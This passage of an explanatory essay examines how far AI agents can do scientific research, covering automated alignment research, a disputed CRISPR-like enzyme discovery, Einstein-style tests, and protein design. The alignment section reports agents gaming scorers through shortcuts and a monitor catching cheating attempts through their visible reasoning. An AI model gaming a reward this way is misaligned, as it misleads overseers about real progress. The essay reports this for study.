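OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. Technical help and experiment monitoring have grown considerably since then, but high-level planning remains a tiny fraction. That fraction is hard to interpret because a decision takes far fewer words than a program. The company's figures on human help are more informative. When agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had to intervene in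 more than half of them.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much, which Anthropic thinks is also somewhat too high.

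Tests with a fixed target give clearer evidence of progress. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

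Public benchmarks have also become too easy. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly perfect scores fifteen months later. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the upper limit of what its tests could measure.

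### Agents that do alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. One of its problems is how people could supervise an AI more capable than themselves. Researchers study this by letting a weak model teach a stronger one, and checking whether the student can do better than its teacher's often mistaken answers would suggest. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine Claude agents. The scorer was the "performance gap recovered":

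PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the same student gets after training on correct answers. For example, if the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents, sharing results on a forum, reached 0.97 in five days at a cost of about $18,000. They designed their own experiments and often succeeded with approaches that the researchers had expected to fail.

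This is an imperfect comparison of human and machine inventiveness, since the people were tuning existing methods while the agents were free to devise new ones. The agents could also submit answers to the scorer as often as they liked, which made it easier to score well by luck. Their best method also worked on new mathematics and coding data, so its success was not just luck. A second method worked for mathematics but failed for coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on a much larger model, using Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they adapted it badly.

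The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In the mathematics data, the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so an agent could choose that answer and ignore the teacher. The researchers noticed this and did not use the mathematics data for the main experiment.

In a follow-up, Anthropic had Claude look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Its methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. For deception, they closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for proposals from six experienced safety researchers. However, Claude's best method performed only 20% better than the best human proposal. Claude had submitted more than 150 attempts in one run and could learn from each result, while the researchers could not revise their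 proposals after testing. Anthropic therefore treats the result as evidence that Claude can find promising methods for people to refine.

In a further test that was closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours trying to improve an early version of a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. A monitoring model found cheating attempts in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work. It could detect them because the agents' written reasoning still tended to reveal what they were doing, which may not be true of later models.

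### Where the agents fall short

All of these agents had a number to improve. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested agents without one. They took three papers that had been selected for talks at ICLR and gave agents each paper's main question and the materials to investigate it, but no access to the results or the internet. They had divided each paper into about ten findings in advance, and counted how many the agents' reports recovered.

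Du and Chung's system, Station, runs six agents built on models from three companies. The agents choose their own directions and publish papers for one another. Du and Chung compared Station with AI Scientist-v2, which ran on the same 2026 models one at a time, and with OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2, in which one agent delegates work to others. All the systems had the same amount of time for experiments.

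| Topic of the original paper | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a game-playing AI makes plans | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Hidden structure in a language model's outputs | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How a network remembers and forgets | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

The first paper dates from 2025, so it may have been in the models' training data. But that can't explain most of Station's lead, because AI Scientist-v2 used the same models and recovered less than a fifth of that paper's findings.

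Station mostly missed the deeper explanations. In the first task, it usually found where the game-playing AI represented its future moves, but it did not find that the AI planned both forwards from the current position and backwards from the goal. In the third task, the agents had to train their own networks, and they often focused on improving the networks' memory instead of explaining it.

In these results, agents do well at writing code, running experiments and tuning a method towards a known target, as in Anthropic's speed test. They have more trouble with three kinds of judgment.

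Research agents have had trouble choosing what to work on. Du and Chung found that their agents spent a lot of effort on directions that human researchers would find uninteresting or unpromising. On the second task, the two rival systems mostly described the hidden structure and did not explore its wider implications. Wen and colleagues' agents soon settled on a few familiar approaches unless each was given a different starting direction. In Anthropic's follow-up, 98% of the methods Claude proposed for sycophancy used the same published technique.

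Another is noticing that a result is wrong. The clearest examples, such as the "improvement" that made things worse, come from models that are now two years old. Newer models make fewer simple mistakes, but the shortcuts in Wen and colleagues' experiment show that a high score can come from a flaw in the test, and people had to decide which scores represented real progress.

Agents also abandon some lines of work too early and others too late. Du and Chung worried that agents might leave difficult questions too early, so they added a supervising agent that made the others commit to a direction for a minimum period, and regular prompts to reconsider whether their work was important. Without these additions, the agents changed direction more often, and recovery on the first task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. But a 2025 study by Ding and Li found that language models in simulated experiments held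 on to hypotheses for too long because they did not recognise results that contradicted them. Making agents more or less persistent will not fix both problems.

### A disputed discovery in biology

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had discovered an enzyme system, which the company described as new, in the DNA of bacteriophages, the viruses that attack bacteria. About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours. The system resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence that biologists have turned into a gene-editing tool. It combines a similar set of DNA repeats with a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes the company as saying that Claude worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists", although people carried out all the laboratory work.

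A team at the University of Copenhagen had been studying the same enzymes for four years. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that one team member, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, called Claude's result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. The New York Times reported in September that Anthropic said it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them.

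The two groups could have reached the same result independently, because both could search public DNA databases, where anyone could find a distinctive pattern. Du and Chung's experiment offers some support for this. In two further tasks, their agents without internet access produced findings that closely matched human papers released after the models' training data ended.

Some of the idea may instead have come from people. A scientist who suggests looking for repeats near reverse transcriptases has supplied much of the answer, even if the agents then do all the searching. This would resemble the program that "discovered" oxygen after its designers had selected the relevant facts. The discovery would look the same either way, so outsiders would need the original instructions and a record of the search to tell how much Claude contributed.

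Whoever deserves the credit, the discovery was not yet a conceptual breakthrough, because as of early October nobody knew what the enzymes did. Like the pulsar signal that Jocelyn Bell Burnell noticed, the finding gave scientists something to explain. CRISPR became important once biologists understood how it worked and could use it for other purposes.

### Are these agents built for discovery?

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (May 2026) that the problem lies in how developers build the agents, and that larger models and better tools will not be enough. They limit this claim to the natural sciences, where experiments are slow and hard to interpret, and accept that AI may work autonomously in mathematics. Their argument has four parts.

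AI skews the choice of research problems towards those with plenty of data and a measurable goal. Bisht and colleagues give the example of solid materials for batteries, where an AI can propose materials that conduct ions well, but people have to decide whether conductivity is the main obstacle or whether finding a material that factories can make would be more useful.

The second is about what the models have read. Published papers leave out most failed experiments and much of the practical knowledge that scientists pick up in the laboratory. This missing material can be very useful for training. In 2016 Paul Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on unpublished records that included failed attempts to make crystals, and it chose conditions for making new crystals better than experienced chemists did.

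Third, developers train models to give answers that people prefer, which makes the answers less varied. Bisht and colleagues asked twelve models from four providers for scientific hypotheses and found that they converged on similar ideas. A model that favours the consensus might have dismissed the five-fold symmetry that Dan Shechtman saw in a crystal in 1982, because the accepted theory ruled it out. Shechtman was right and later won a Nobel Prize. Finally, most scientific benchmarks test single predictions, so high scores do not show that an AI could manage a long investigation.

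Some of these weaknesses look easier to fix than the paper suggests. Raccuglia's result shows that developers can supply the missing failures if laboratories record them. Wen and colleagues kept their agents' ideas varied by giving each agent a different starting direction. Bisht and colleagues also cite a finding that the software around a model explains very little of an agent's success compared with the model itself. But Station recovered at least three times as many findings as AI Scientist-v2 with the same models, which suggests that the software matters more than that, although Station also had the advantage of combining the models.

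Optimists reply that judgment will improve along with the agents' other abilities. In the *Nature* paper, the AI Scientist's review scores rose steadily as its developers switched to newer models. Jeff Clune, one of the developers, expects communities of AI agents to build on their own discoveries and bring about "the next major scientific revolution", according to UBC Computer Science's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026).

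Anthropic has tried to measure research judgment directly. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour while working with Claude. It then showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, judged whether each model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. The best model's suggestions were judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic chose moments when the researcher's decision was poor, so this does not show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. The improvement over five months is more meaningful, though it depends on Claude's assessment and covers only the next step in a project that somebody else chose.

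Anthropic also argues that AI could greatly speed up AI research even if it never develops good judgment about what to study. It says most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart. This is a plausible account of how machine learning advances, and it is an answer to the claim that agents cannot contribute much until they choose their own problems. But people would still have to supply the rare ideas, which are the ones that would count as conceptual breakthroughs.

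## Tests of whether AI can invent a new framework

It is hard to test whether an AI can produce the rare ideas that reorganise a field, because nobody can write an exam question about an idea that doesn't exist yet. The Einstein test uses an old idea instead. Researchers train a model only on what people knew before a famous discovery, describe the unsolved problems of the time, and see whether the model makes the discovery.

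### How the test works

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a well-known version of this test at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, as 张 reports. The model would learn only from material dated 1911 or earlier, then try to arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis sees this as a test of whether an AI is truly general.

In a more careful version, the developers submit the design of their system before a committee of experts chooses the discovery. The committee then compiles what people knew before that discovery for the system to train on and consult. It also describes the open problems of the day, without drawing attention to the facts that later turned out to be crucial. If the system asks for an experiment, a second team supplies the result, provided that scientists of the period could have obtained it. The system passes if its theory is equivalent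 to the historical one, or better.

The assistants matter because some discoveries depended on measurements that nobody had bothered to take. Lavoisier needed to weigh the air around a reaction, and a system that could only read older chemists' reports would have found few such measurements.

The cut-off date also affects what the test measures. In 1907, Einstein published the central idea of general relativity, that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable inside a small closed room. By 1911 he had used it to predict that gravity bends light. A model with Hassabis's 1911 cut-off could therefore read about the conceptual leap and would mainly have to find the right mathematics. That would still be an extraordinary achievement, but a 1906 cut-off would also test whether the model could make the leap itself.

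### Models trained on old books

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained Machina Mirabilis, a model with 3.29 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), on text written before 1900. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes a version that made five passes through a collection of old physics texts after its general training. Later stages taught it to follow instructions and used reinforcement learning to encourage discovery. *GPT-1905* describes a related model trained on about 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from pre-1905 books and newspapers.

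Hla hoped the pre-1900 model would arrive at quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. The prompts described observations that physicists of the time could have made. For general relativity, Hla also supplied Einstein's thought experiment about a physicist in an elevator.

The model came closest on the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. According to 张, it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. Einstein had proposed something similar in 1905, but with an equation:

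K = hν − W

Here K is the greatest energy an escaping electron can have, h is a constant, ν is the frequency of the light, and W is the energy an electron needs to leave the metal. The equation explains why dim violet light can free electrons when bright red light can't. Each packet of red light carries too little energy, however many arrive. Hla's model did not derive any such prediction from its pulses. On most attempts it imitated the physics writing of the period without connecting the facts.

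A larger model called talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including scientific journals, patents and court cases. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) suggest testing such models on later inventions, like the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation.

So far they have run a more modest test, in which they showed their historical models a few programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones. The models solved a small share of the problems, always with a single line of code or a minor change to an example. For instance, when given a function that shifts every letter five places forward in the alphabet, talkie changed a plus sign to a minus to write the function that reverses the shift.

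Despite its 1930 cutoff, Talkie also reproduces some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. An earlier version could name laws from Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. 张 adds that the 1930 model sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly.

Later knowledge can still leak in. Libraries misdate documents, and publishers add modern introductions and footnotes to old books. Levine and colleagues tried transcribing scanned pages with modern AI software, but it inserted modern facts. They also used Claude to rate talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it, which gave talkie some modern habits. One early version wrote in numbered lists like a website.

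Success is difficult to interpret because a single footnote about curved space could give away much of general relativity, and that footnote would be hard to find among billions of words of training text. Hla's standard base model was also trained on some text from after 1900, which is why there is a separate version trained without it.

Failure is even less informative, because the models are so small. Meta trained Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many as talkie. Old text is also worse for training. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on conventional transcriptions of old pages learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on clean human transcriptions. Automatic tidying raised this to about 70%.

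Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web pages, using the same design and amount of computation. The twin did better on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language and arithmetic. A historical model of this size is therefore best compared with a modern model of the same size. Nobody expects the modern twin to invent a new framework for physics either.

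Larger models may not solve the problem. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. There may simply not be enough surviving text from before 1911 to train an equivalent of today's best models, unless developers find ways to learn much more from each page. (Einstein managed with far less reading.)

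### Hiding a discovery from a modern model

Another option is to use a modern model and disguise the question. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, restates landmark discoveries as puzzles without the usual technical terms, so that a model has to work out the solution instead of recalling it.

An experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much hiding the names in a test can affect the result. The researchers gave an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters two rival explanations of the same evidence and asked which was the reinterpretation. One pair concerned the 1998 finding that distant exploding stars were fainter than expected. One explanation was dark energy, which speeds up the expansion of the universe, and the other was grey dust that dimmed the light. The researchers ran each pair twelve times with the real names, twelve times with every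 name replaced, and twelve times with the names replaced and without the figures for how well each explanation fitted the data.

| Case | Real names | Names replaced | Names replaced, no fit figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
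| All trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The model did well when it could recognise the episode and no better than the 50% expected from guessing when it couldn't. Relativity was the exception because its formula contains 1/√(1 − v²), which is recognisable even when the letters around it change. New names are therefore not enough to disguise a puzzle about relativity.

Loss of recall explains only part of the drop, because the model also did much worse on the two invented cases, which it could not have read about in a history of science. Names also carry meaning, and a physicist would find it harder to judge two theories if someone replaced every name in them. The model was a small one from 2025, so the result is better evidence about how to design the test than about what current systems can do.

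Only a discovery that nobody has yet made is completely safe from leakage. A forward-looking Einstein test would give an AI everything people know today and require a new breakthrough. The AI could not have read the answer, but people might need decades to recognise that it was right.

### Zahavy's argument that language models cannot jump

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) gives a reason to expect language models of any size to fail the test. Tom Zahavy works at Google DeepMind, where he contributed to AlphaProof, so his doubts do not come from underrating AI's mathematical ability.

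Zahavy begins with three kinds of reasoning distinguished by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If rain wets the street and it is raining, then the street is wet. Induction infers a rule from many cases, such as seeing wet streets on many rainy days. Abduction proposes an explanation for something surprising. If the street is wet on a clear morning, perhaps it rained overnight. Zahavy argues that AI has mastered induction and is rapidly mastering deduction, but that neither could have produced general relativity.

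Induction needs data that the existing theory fails to fit. In 1907 there was hardly any, because Newton's law of gravity was extremely accurate. Its one known failure was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. It might well have added a planet too, because curved space makes a theory more complicated before it makes it simpler. The most famous confirmation of general relativity, Arthur Eddington's measurement of starlight bending around the sun, came four years after Einstein finished the theory.

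Deduction works out what follows from a set of assumptions, but Einstein needed new assumptions. Zahavy concedes that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it the assumptions Einstein had in 1915. It might even have avoided a mistake that took Einstein two years to correct. In 1913, he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly believed that the equations disagreed with Newton's law for weak gravity.

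That leaves abduction. Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed elevator that is accelerating through empty space. If the physicist lets go of a ball and a feather, the floor rushes up and hits both at the same moment. To the physicist, they seem to fall just as they would on an airless Earth. In Newton's theory, by contrast, this depends on an unexplained equality:

mᵢ a = m_g g

In the equation mᵢa = m_g g, the inertial mass mᵢ measures how hard an object is to accelerate, and the gravitational mass m_g measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. All objects fall with the same acceleration, a = g, only if the two masses are equal. Experiments had confirmed that they are equal to about one part in a billion, but Newton's theory did not explain why. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable to someone inside an elevator, so the equality of the two masses is no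 longer a coincidence.

Much of the rest follows by deduction. Light crossing the accelerating elevator must seem to curve downwards, because the floor rises while the light travels. Gravity must therefore bend light too. In an elevator three metres wide on Earth, the light would drop by less than the width of a proton, so no everyday observation could have suggested this.

Zahavy believes that Einstein made the jump by imagining physical sensations, and that language models can't do this because they handle words without any experience of what the words refer to. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he thinks they can do an easier kind of abduction, choosing among known explanations as a doctor matches symptoms to a disease, but can't invent a cause that nobody has described.

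His remedy is a world model, a system that simulates an environment and responds to actions within it. Google DeepMind's Genie is an early example. A video generator can show a falling elevator because its training videos show things falling, but an AI with a world model could cut the cable in simulation, observe what happens, and try a variation.

### Does the jump need a body?

Zahavy's point about the lack of an error signal applies best to systems that only fit data. Developers train language models by reducing errors, but a trained model can then look for contradictions without any further error signal. Einstein had contradictions to work with, such as the one between special relativity, which allows no influence to travel faster than light, and Newton's gravity, which acts instantly across any distance. Zahavy himself thinks an AI could spot this kind of contradiction, much as it spots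 a bug in a program. He is right that noticing a contradiction does not resolve it, but noticing it would give the search for a new theory a starting point.

The equality of the two masses was also a clue that could be found without a body. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes Farmer's suggestion that Einstein's insight was an "identity abduction", the recognition that two separately developed ideas are the same. A diagram or an equation can reveal such an identity. The program AI-Newton found that the two masses were equal, but discarded the result as a duplicate. It had no body, but its more obvious deficiency was that it was not designed to investigate why the masses were equal.

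Another objection, from Zheng-Xin, is that there are other routes to general relativity. Richard Feynman later reached the same equations largely by deduction, starting from special relativity and quantum field theory and treating gravity as the effect of a massless particle. This shows that the theory can be reached without Einstein's elevator thought experiment. However, quantum field theory did not exist in 1915, so neither Einstein nor a model with a 1911 cut-off could have used Feynman's route.

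Balani and Panda's own counterexample is Max Planck, who introduced the idea that energy comes in packets in 1900. Physicists wanted to know how much light a hot object gives off at each frequency. Classical physics assigns every possible vibration of the light the same average energy, kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. There are more and more possible vibrations at higher frequencies, so the total comes out infinite. Planck proposed that a vibration at frequency ν can only gain or lose energy in units of hν, which changes its average energy to

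hν / (e^(hν/kT) − 1).

At low frequencies the average energy is close to kT. At a frequency where one unit of energy is ten times kT, the average falls to about 1/2,200 of the classical value, because a vibration rarely has even one unit. The total energy is then finite. Planck reached this result through equations and methods of counting that he disliked, without imagining any bodily experience.

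This is the best reply to Zahavy's claim about bodies, but Balani and Panda draw a doubtful lesson from it. They say that Planck had no dataset to compress and revised the theory solely because of the impossible infinity. In fact, in October 1900 Planck found a formula that fitted new measurements, and only then looked for a way to derive it. Shalyt and colleagues therefore group his early formula with Kepler's laws, as an equation that fitted the data without a principle behind it. This history makes the discovery look easier for AI, since existing programs can already find formulas that fit data, although deriving the formula was the harder step.

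Balani and Panda conclude from Planck's case that a system can abandon a bad theory only if being wrong carries a physical penalty, which they say a language model with fixed parameters never experiences. They point to tests in which a model's accuracy fell from 100% to 17% as problems became harder, while the spread of its answers hardly changed. A model that is equally confident when right and when wrong will be bad at noticing that a theory has failed. But it isn't clear why the penalty must be physical. Planck's mistakes did not use up more of his energy than his successes did, and an agent that runs experiments can also receive results that rule out its theory.

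Balani and Panda also cite more direct evidence of a weakness. In a test by Sun and Saparov (2025), models had to propose the simplest explanation for events in small artificial worlds. The models did reasonably well in simple worlds and much worse in complicated ones, even after reinforcement learning.

World models may help with some of this, but a simulator that learns from video can reproduce only what the video shows, and no video shows light dropping by less than the width of a proton. The AI would still need to take the principle from the simulation and deduce the rest. The orbit experiments also show that a network can predict motion almost perfectly without using the underlying law.

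Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences, but he says that every field needs the jump, with mathematicians exploring an abstract landscape instead of a physical one. The new ideas in the unit-distance and Riemann proofs count against any claim that language models can never contribute a new idea, but they do not show that a model could have found the equivalence of gravity and acceleration. Zahavy's point that fitting data better is not enough to produce a new framework still holds. He has not shown that a language model able to reason, run experiments and look for contradictions cannot produce one.

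### Does new science need a community?

The sociologist Collins, whose criticism of BACON appears in an earlier section, thinks the missing ingredient is social. Collins argues that human intelligence lies in societies rather than individual brains. English, for example, belongs to the society that speaks it, and no single speaker controls how it develops. Individuals absorb knowledge from the groups they join, as a thermometer takes on the temperature of its surroundings. Language models seem to belong to these groups because they have learned from what the members wrote.

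This works as long as the language already exists. At the frontier, scientists are still deciding what to look for and what counts as a result, and they invent words as they go. In Collins's view, an AI that only reads the finished papers can't take part in this process, because it is over by the time the papers are written.

Special relativity is a good illustration. One of its equations gives the time measured by a moving observer:

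t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

In this equation, t and x are the time and place of an event for an observer at rest, v is the other observer's speed, and c is the speed of light. Zahavy notes that physicists had this equation before Einstein, and that Henri Poincaré called t′ "fictitious time". Einstein declared that t′ was simply time. This changed the meaning of "time" but not the equation, so a program that searches for better equations would have found nothing to improve.

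The example also shows a weakness in Collins's argument. Einstein proposed the new meaning while working in a patent office, and the community's main contribution was to discuss and eventually accept it. An AI could in principle make such a proposal and leave the acceptance to people.

Agents might also form communities of their own. Du and Chung's agents already publish papers for one another. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, propose an economy in which agents and human scientists trade data, compete for laboratory time and receive credit for their work. They agree with Collins that science is a collective process. The markets they propose would help decide which experiments to fund, but would not determine what a concept such as "time" should mean.

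There is some evidence that agents can develop new language. Shalyt and colleagues cite experiments in which cooperating agents drifted from ordinary language towards codes suited to their task. Those codes served goals that people had set, and they are far from a new concept in physics. Still, Collins's argument seems to better support keeping AI scientists in contact with working researchers than concluding that they can never contribute to the language of science.

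### How original are AI's research ideas?

Even human scientists rarely invent a new framework, so researchers have also studied the more ordinary ideas that AI proposes. The largest survey is Evans (2026), *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. Language models derived new ideas from recent preprints in the life sciences, chemistry and the social sciences. Evans then invited each preprint's authors to rate the ideas for novelty, feasibility, likelihood of being true, and whether they would want to adopt them. The invitations covered 121,640 preprints, and 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

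Models that answer without an extended reasoning stage kept producing similar ideas, while reasoning models covered a wider range. No model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, which says that an expected effect or relationship does not exist. This matters because new frameworks sometimes begin by denying that something exists, as when Einstein dropped the ether.

The scientists had biases too. They preferred ideas that resembled their own, and they cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. Physicists in 1905 with the same preferences might have rated special relativity poorly. Evans also reports that a model based on Qwen3-14B (2025) learned to predict the ratings up to 27% better than leading models. It could score research ideas quickly, but an agent trained to earn high scores from it would presumably also learn the scientists' preference for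 familiar ideas.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, used no human ratings. They gave research agents five related papers at a time and asked for a new idea, which produced 219,655 usable ideas in 12 fields. They then used a separate program to turn each idea into a list of numbers, so they could measure how much any two ideas differed in meaning.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
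|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in one research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The agents' ideas stayed closer to their starting papers and to one another than human work did, although the agents were told to be novel. One set of agents, Agent Laboratory, was told to be "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". Its ideas moved almost as far from the starting papers as human work did, at a distance of 0.382, but they were more alike than those of any other set of agents.

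Some of these comparisons favour people. A human paper counted as a follow-up if it cited at least one of the five starting papers, and scientists often cite work that has little to do with their main subject. The keyword measure gives higher scores to ideas that agree with the majority, so an idea that opened a new field might score close to zero. The finding that AI ideas are bunched together is more secure, since it held in 11 of the 12 fields. The exception was mathematics, where AI has also had its greatest successes.

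The strongest of the five models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 2026, produced the least varied ideas and stayed closest to the starting papers, so the results can't be blamed only on weak models. The other four were small open models that were much weaker, including Llama 3.1, which is more than two years old. OpenAI has since released better models, which may behave differently.

Choosing a research direction also requires some sense of what is likely to work. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models for this, using 4,760 results from January 2024 to March 2026. GPT-5.4 was again the newest model. The others were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R1, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024.

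When asked which of four methods had produced a result, GPT-5.4 answered correctly 79% of the time. When it had to propose a method itself, its proposals scored only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to the method actually used, though they were usually more feasible than you would expect from that score. When asked whether a result would happen by a given date, every model scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

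One question was whether researchers would show, by December 2025, that a certain type of drug acting on the body's opioid receptors could strengthen the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening their effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 predicted that they would not, on the grounds that such a specific finding was unlikely, and estimated November 2029 instead. The result appeared in December 2025. On average, GPT-5.4's dates were nine and a half months too late.

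The guess about the opioid drugs was wrong but sensible, since most specific predictions of this kind fail. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.4 did no better than chance, even on results from before its training data ended, some of which it had probably read about. Wu and colleagues found that searching the older literature improved the forecasts, so the low scores partly reflect a failure to use what was already known. The methods the models proposed are more revealing. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, they became much more detailed and novel, but their similarity to the methods that worked rose only from 2.2 to 3.3 out of 10.

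## Specialised and general systems compared

General models overtook specialised provers in mathematics in 2025, but the two differed in more than breadth, so breadth may not be the reason. A better comparison would use a problem that both kinds of system have attempted recently.

The claim that conceptual progress "needs generality" has to be clearer before it can be tested. It could mean that a system must learn from many fields (breadth of training), that it must be good at many kinds of task (breadth of skill), or that it must be able to run specialised programs such as AlphaFold (access to tools). A system can have one of these without the others. For example, a model of moving fluids that learns from oceans, aircraft and stars has fairly broad training but only one skill. A language model that is bad at predicting protein shapes can still run AlphaFold.

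### Designing proteins that bind to a target

A binder is a small protein that attaches to a chosen target protein, for instance to block a signal involved in inflammation or cancer. Specialised software usually designs binders in three steps. One program generates a shape that fits against the target, a second finds a sequence of amino acids that should fold into that shape, and a third predicts how the new protein and the target would fit together. Designers keep the candidates that get high confidence scores in the third step, and a laboratory tests whether they bind. The hit rate is the share of tested candidates that bind.

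OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, describes general models taking over the first step. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes by reasoning and writing ordinary code, without calling any specialised biology model. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) gives the example of IL-7Rα, a protein on immune cells. The model first proposed how the binder and the target would touch, then wrote code to search for shapes and amino acids that would support that contact. Specialised models then supplied the sequences and chose which candidates to test. The company Onava made and tested 322 of the designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound.

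Several specialised systems have designed binders for four of the same five targets. ByteDance's Protenix team collects these systems' hit rates in *PXDesign* (2025), a paper about its own specialised system. The numbers for GPT-6.2 come from oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

| Target | Binders from GPT-6.2 | RFdiffusion hit rate | AlphaProteo hit rate | PXDesign hit rate |
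|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL-17A | 18 | – | – | – |
| VEGF-A | 8 | – | 21% | 47% |
| PD-L1 | 5 | 13% | 11% | 73% |
| IL-7Rα | 3 | 17% | 25% | 40% (earlier version) |
| TrkA | 1 | 0% | 5% | 20% |

More than half of GPT-6.2's binders were for IL-17A, the one target missing from the other columns. If OpenAI divided the 322 designs evenly among the five targets, GPT-6.2's hit rate on the remaining four was about 7%, and it did worse than AlphaProteo and PXDesign on each of them.

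凤凰网 compares OpenAI's 10.9% with the 19% average in the original RFdiffusion paper, but the two figures cover different sets of targets. RFdiffusion averaged 10% on the three targets that both tests included.

Comparing results on the same target isn't entirely fair either, because hit rates depend heavily on how designers choose which candidates to test. The Protenix team used a newer predictor to re-rank the 95 designs per target that RFdiffusion's developers had already tested. Among the top 10 or 15, the hit rate was higher for every target.

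Laboratories also calculate hit rates differently. The Protenix team found 8 binders among the 11 designs it tested against PD-L1, but it had excluded six more designs because the laboratory could not produce enough of the protein. Counting those as failures would lower the hit rate from 73% to 47%. The samples are small, so the rates are uncertain. PXDesign's 20% for TrkA comes from 3 binders out of 15 designs, which is compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 48%.

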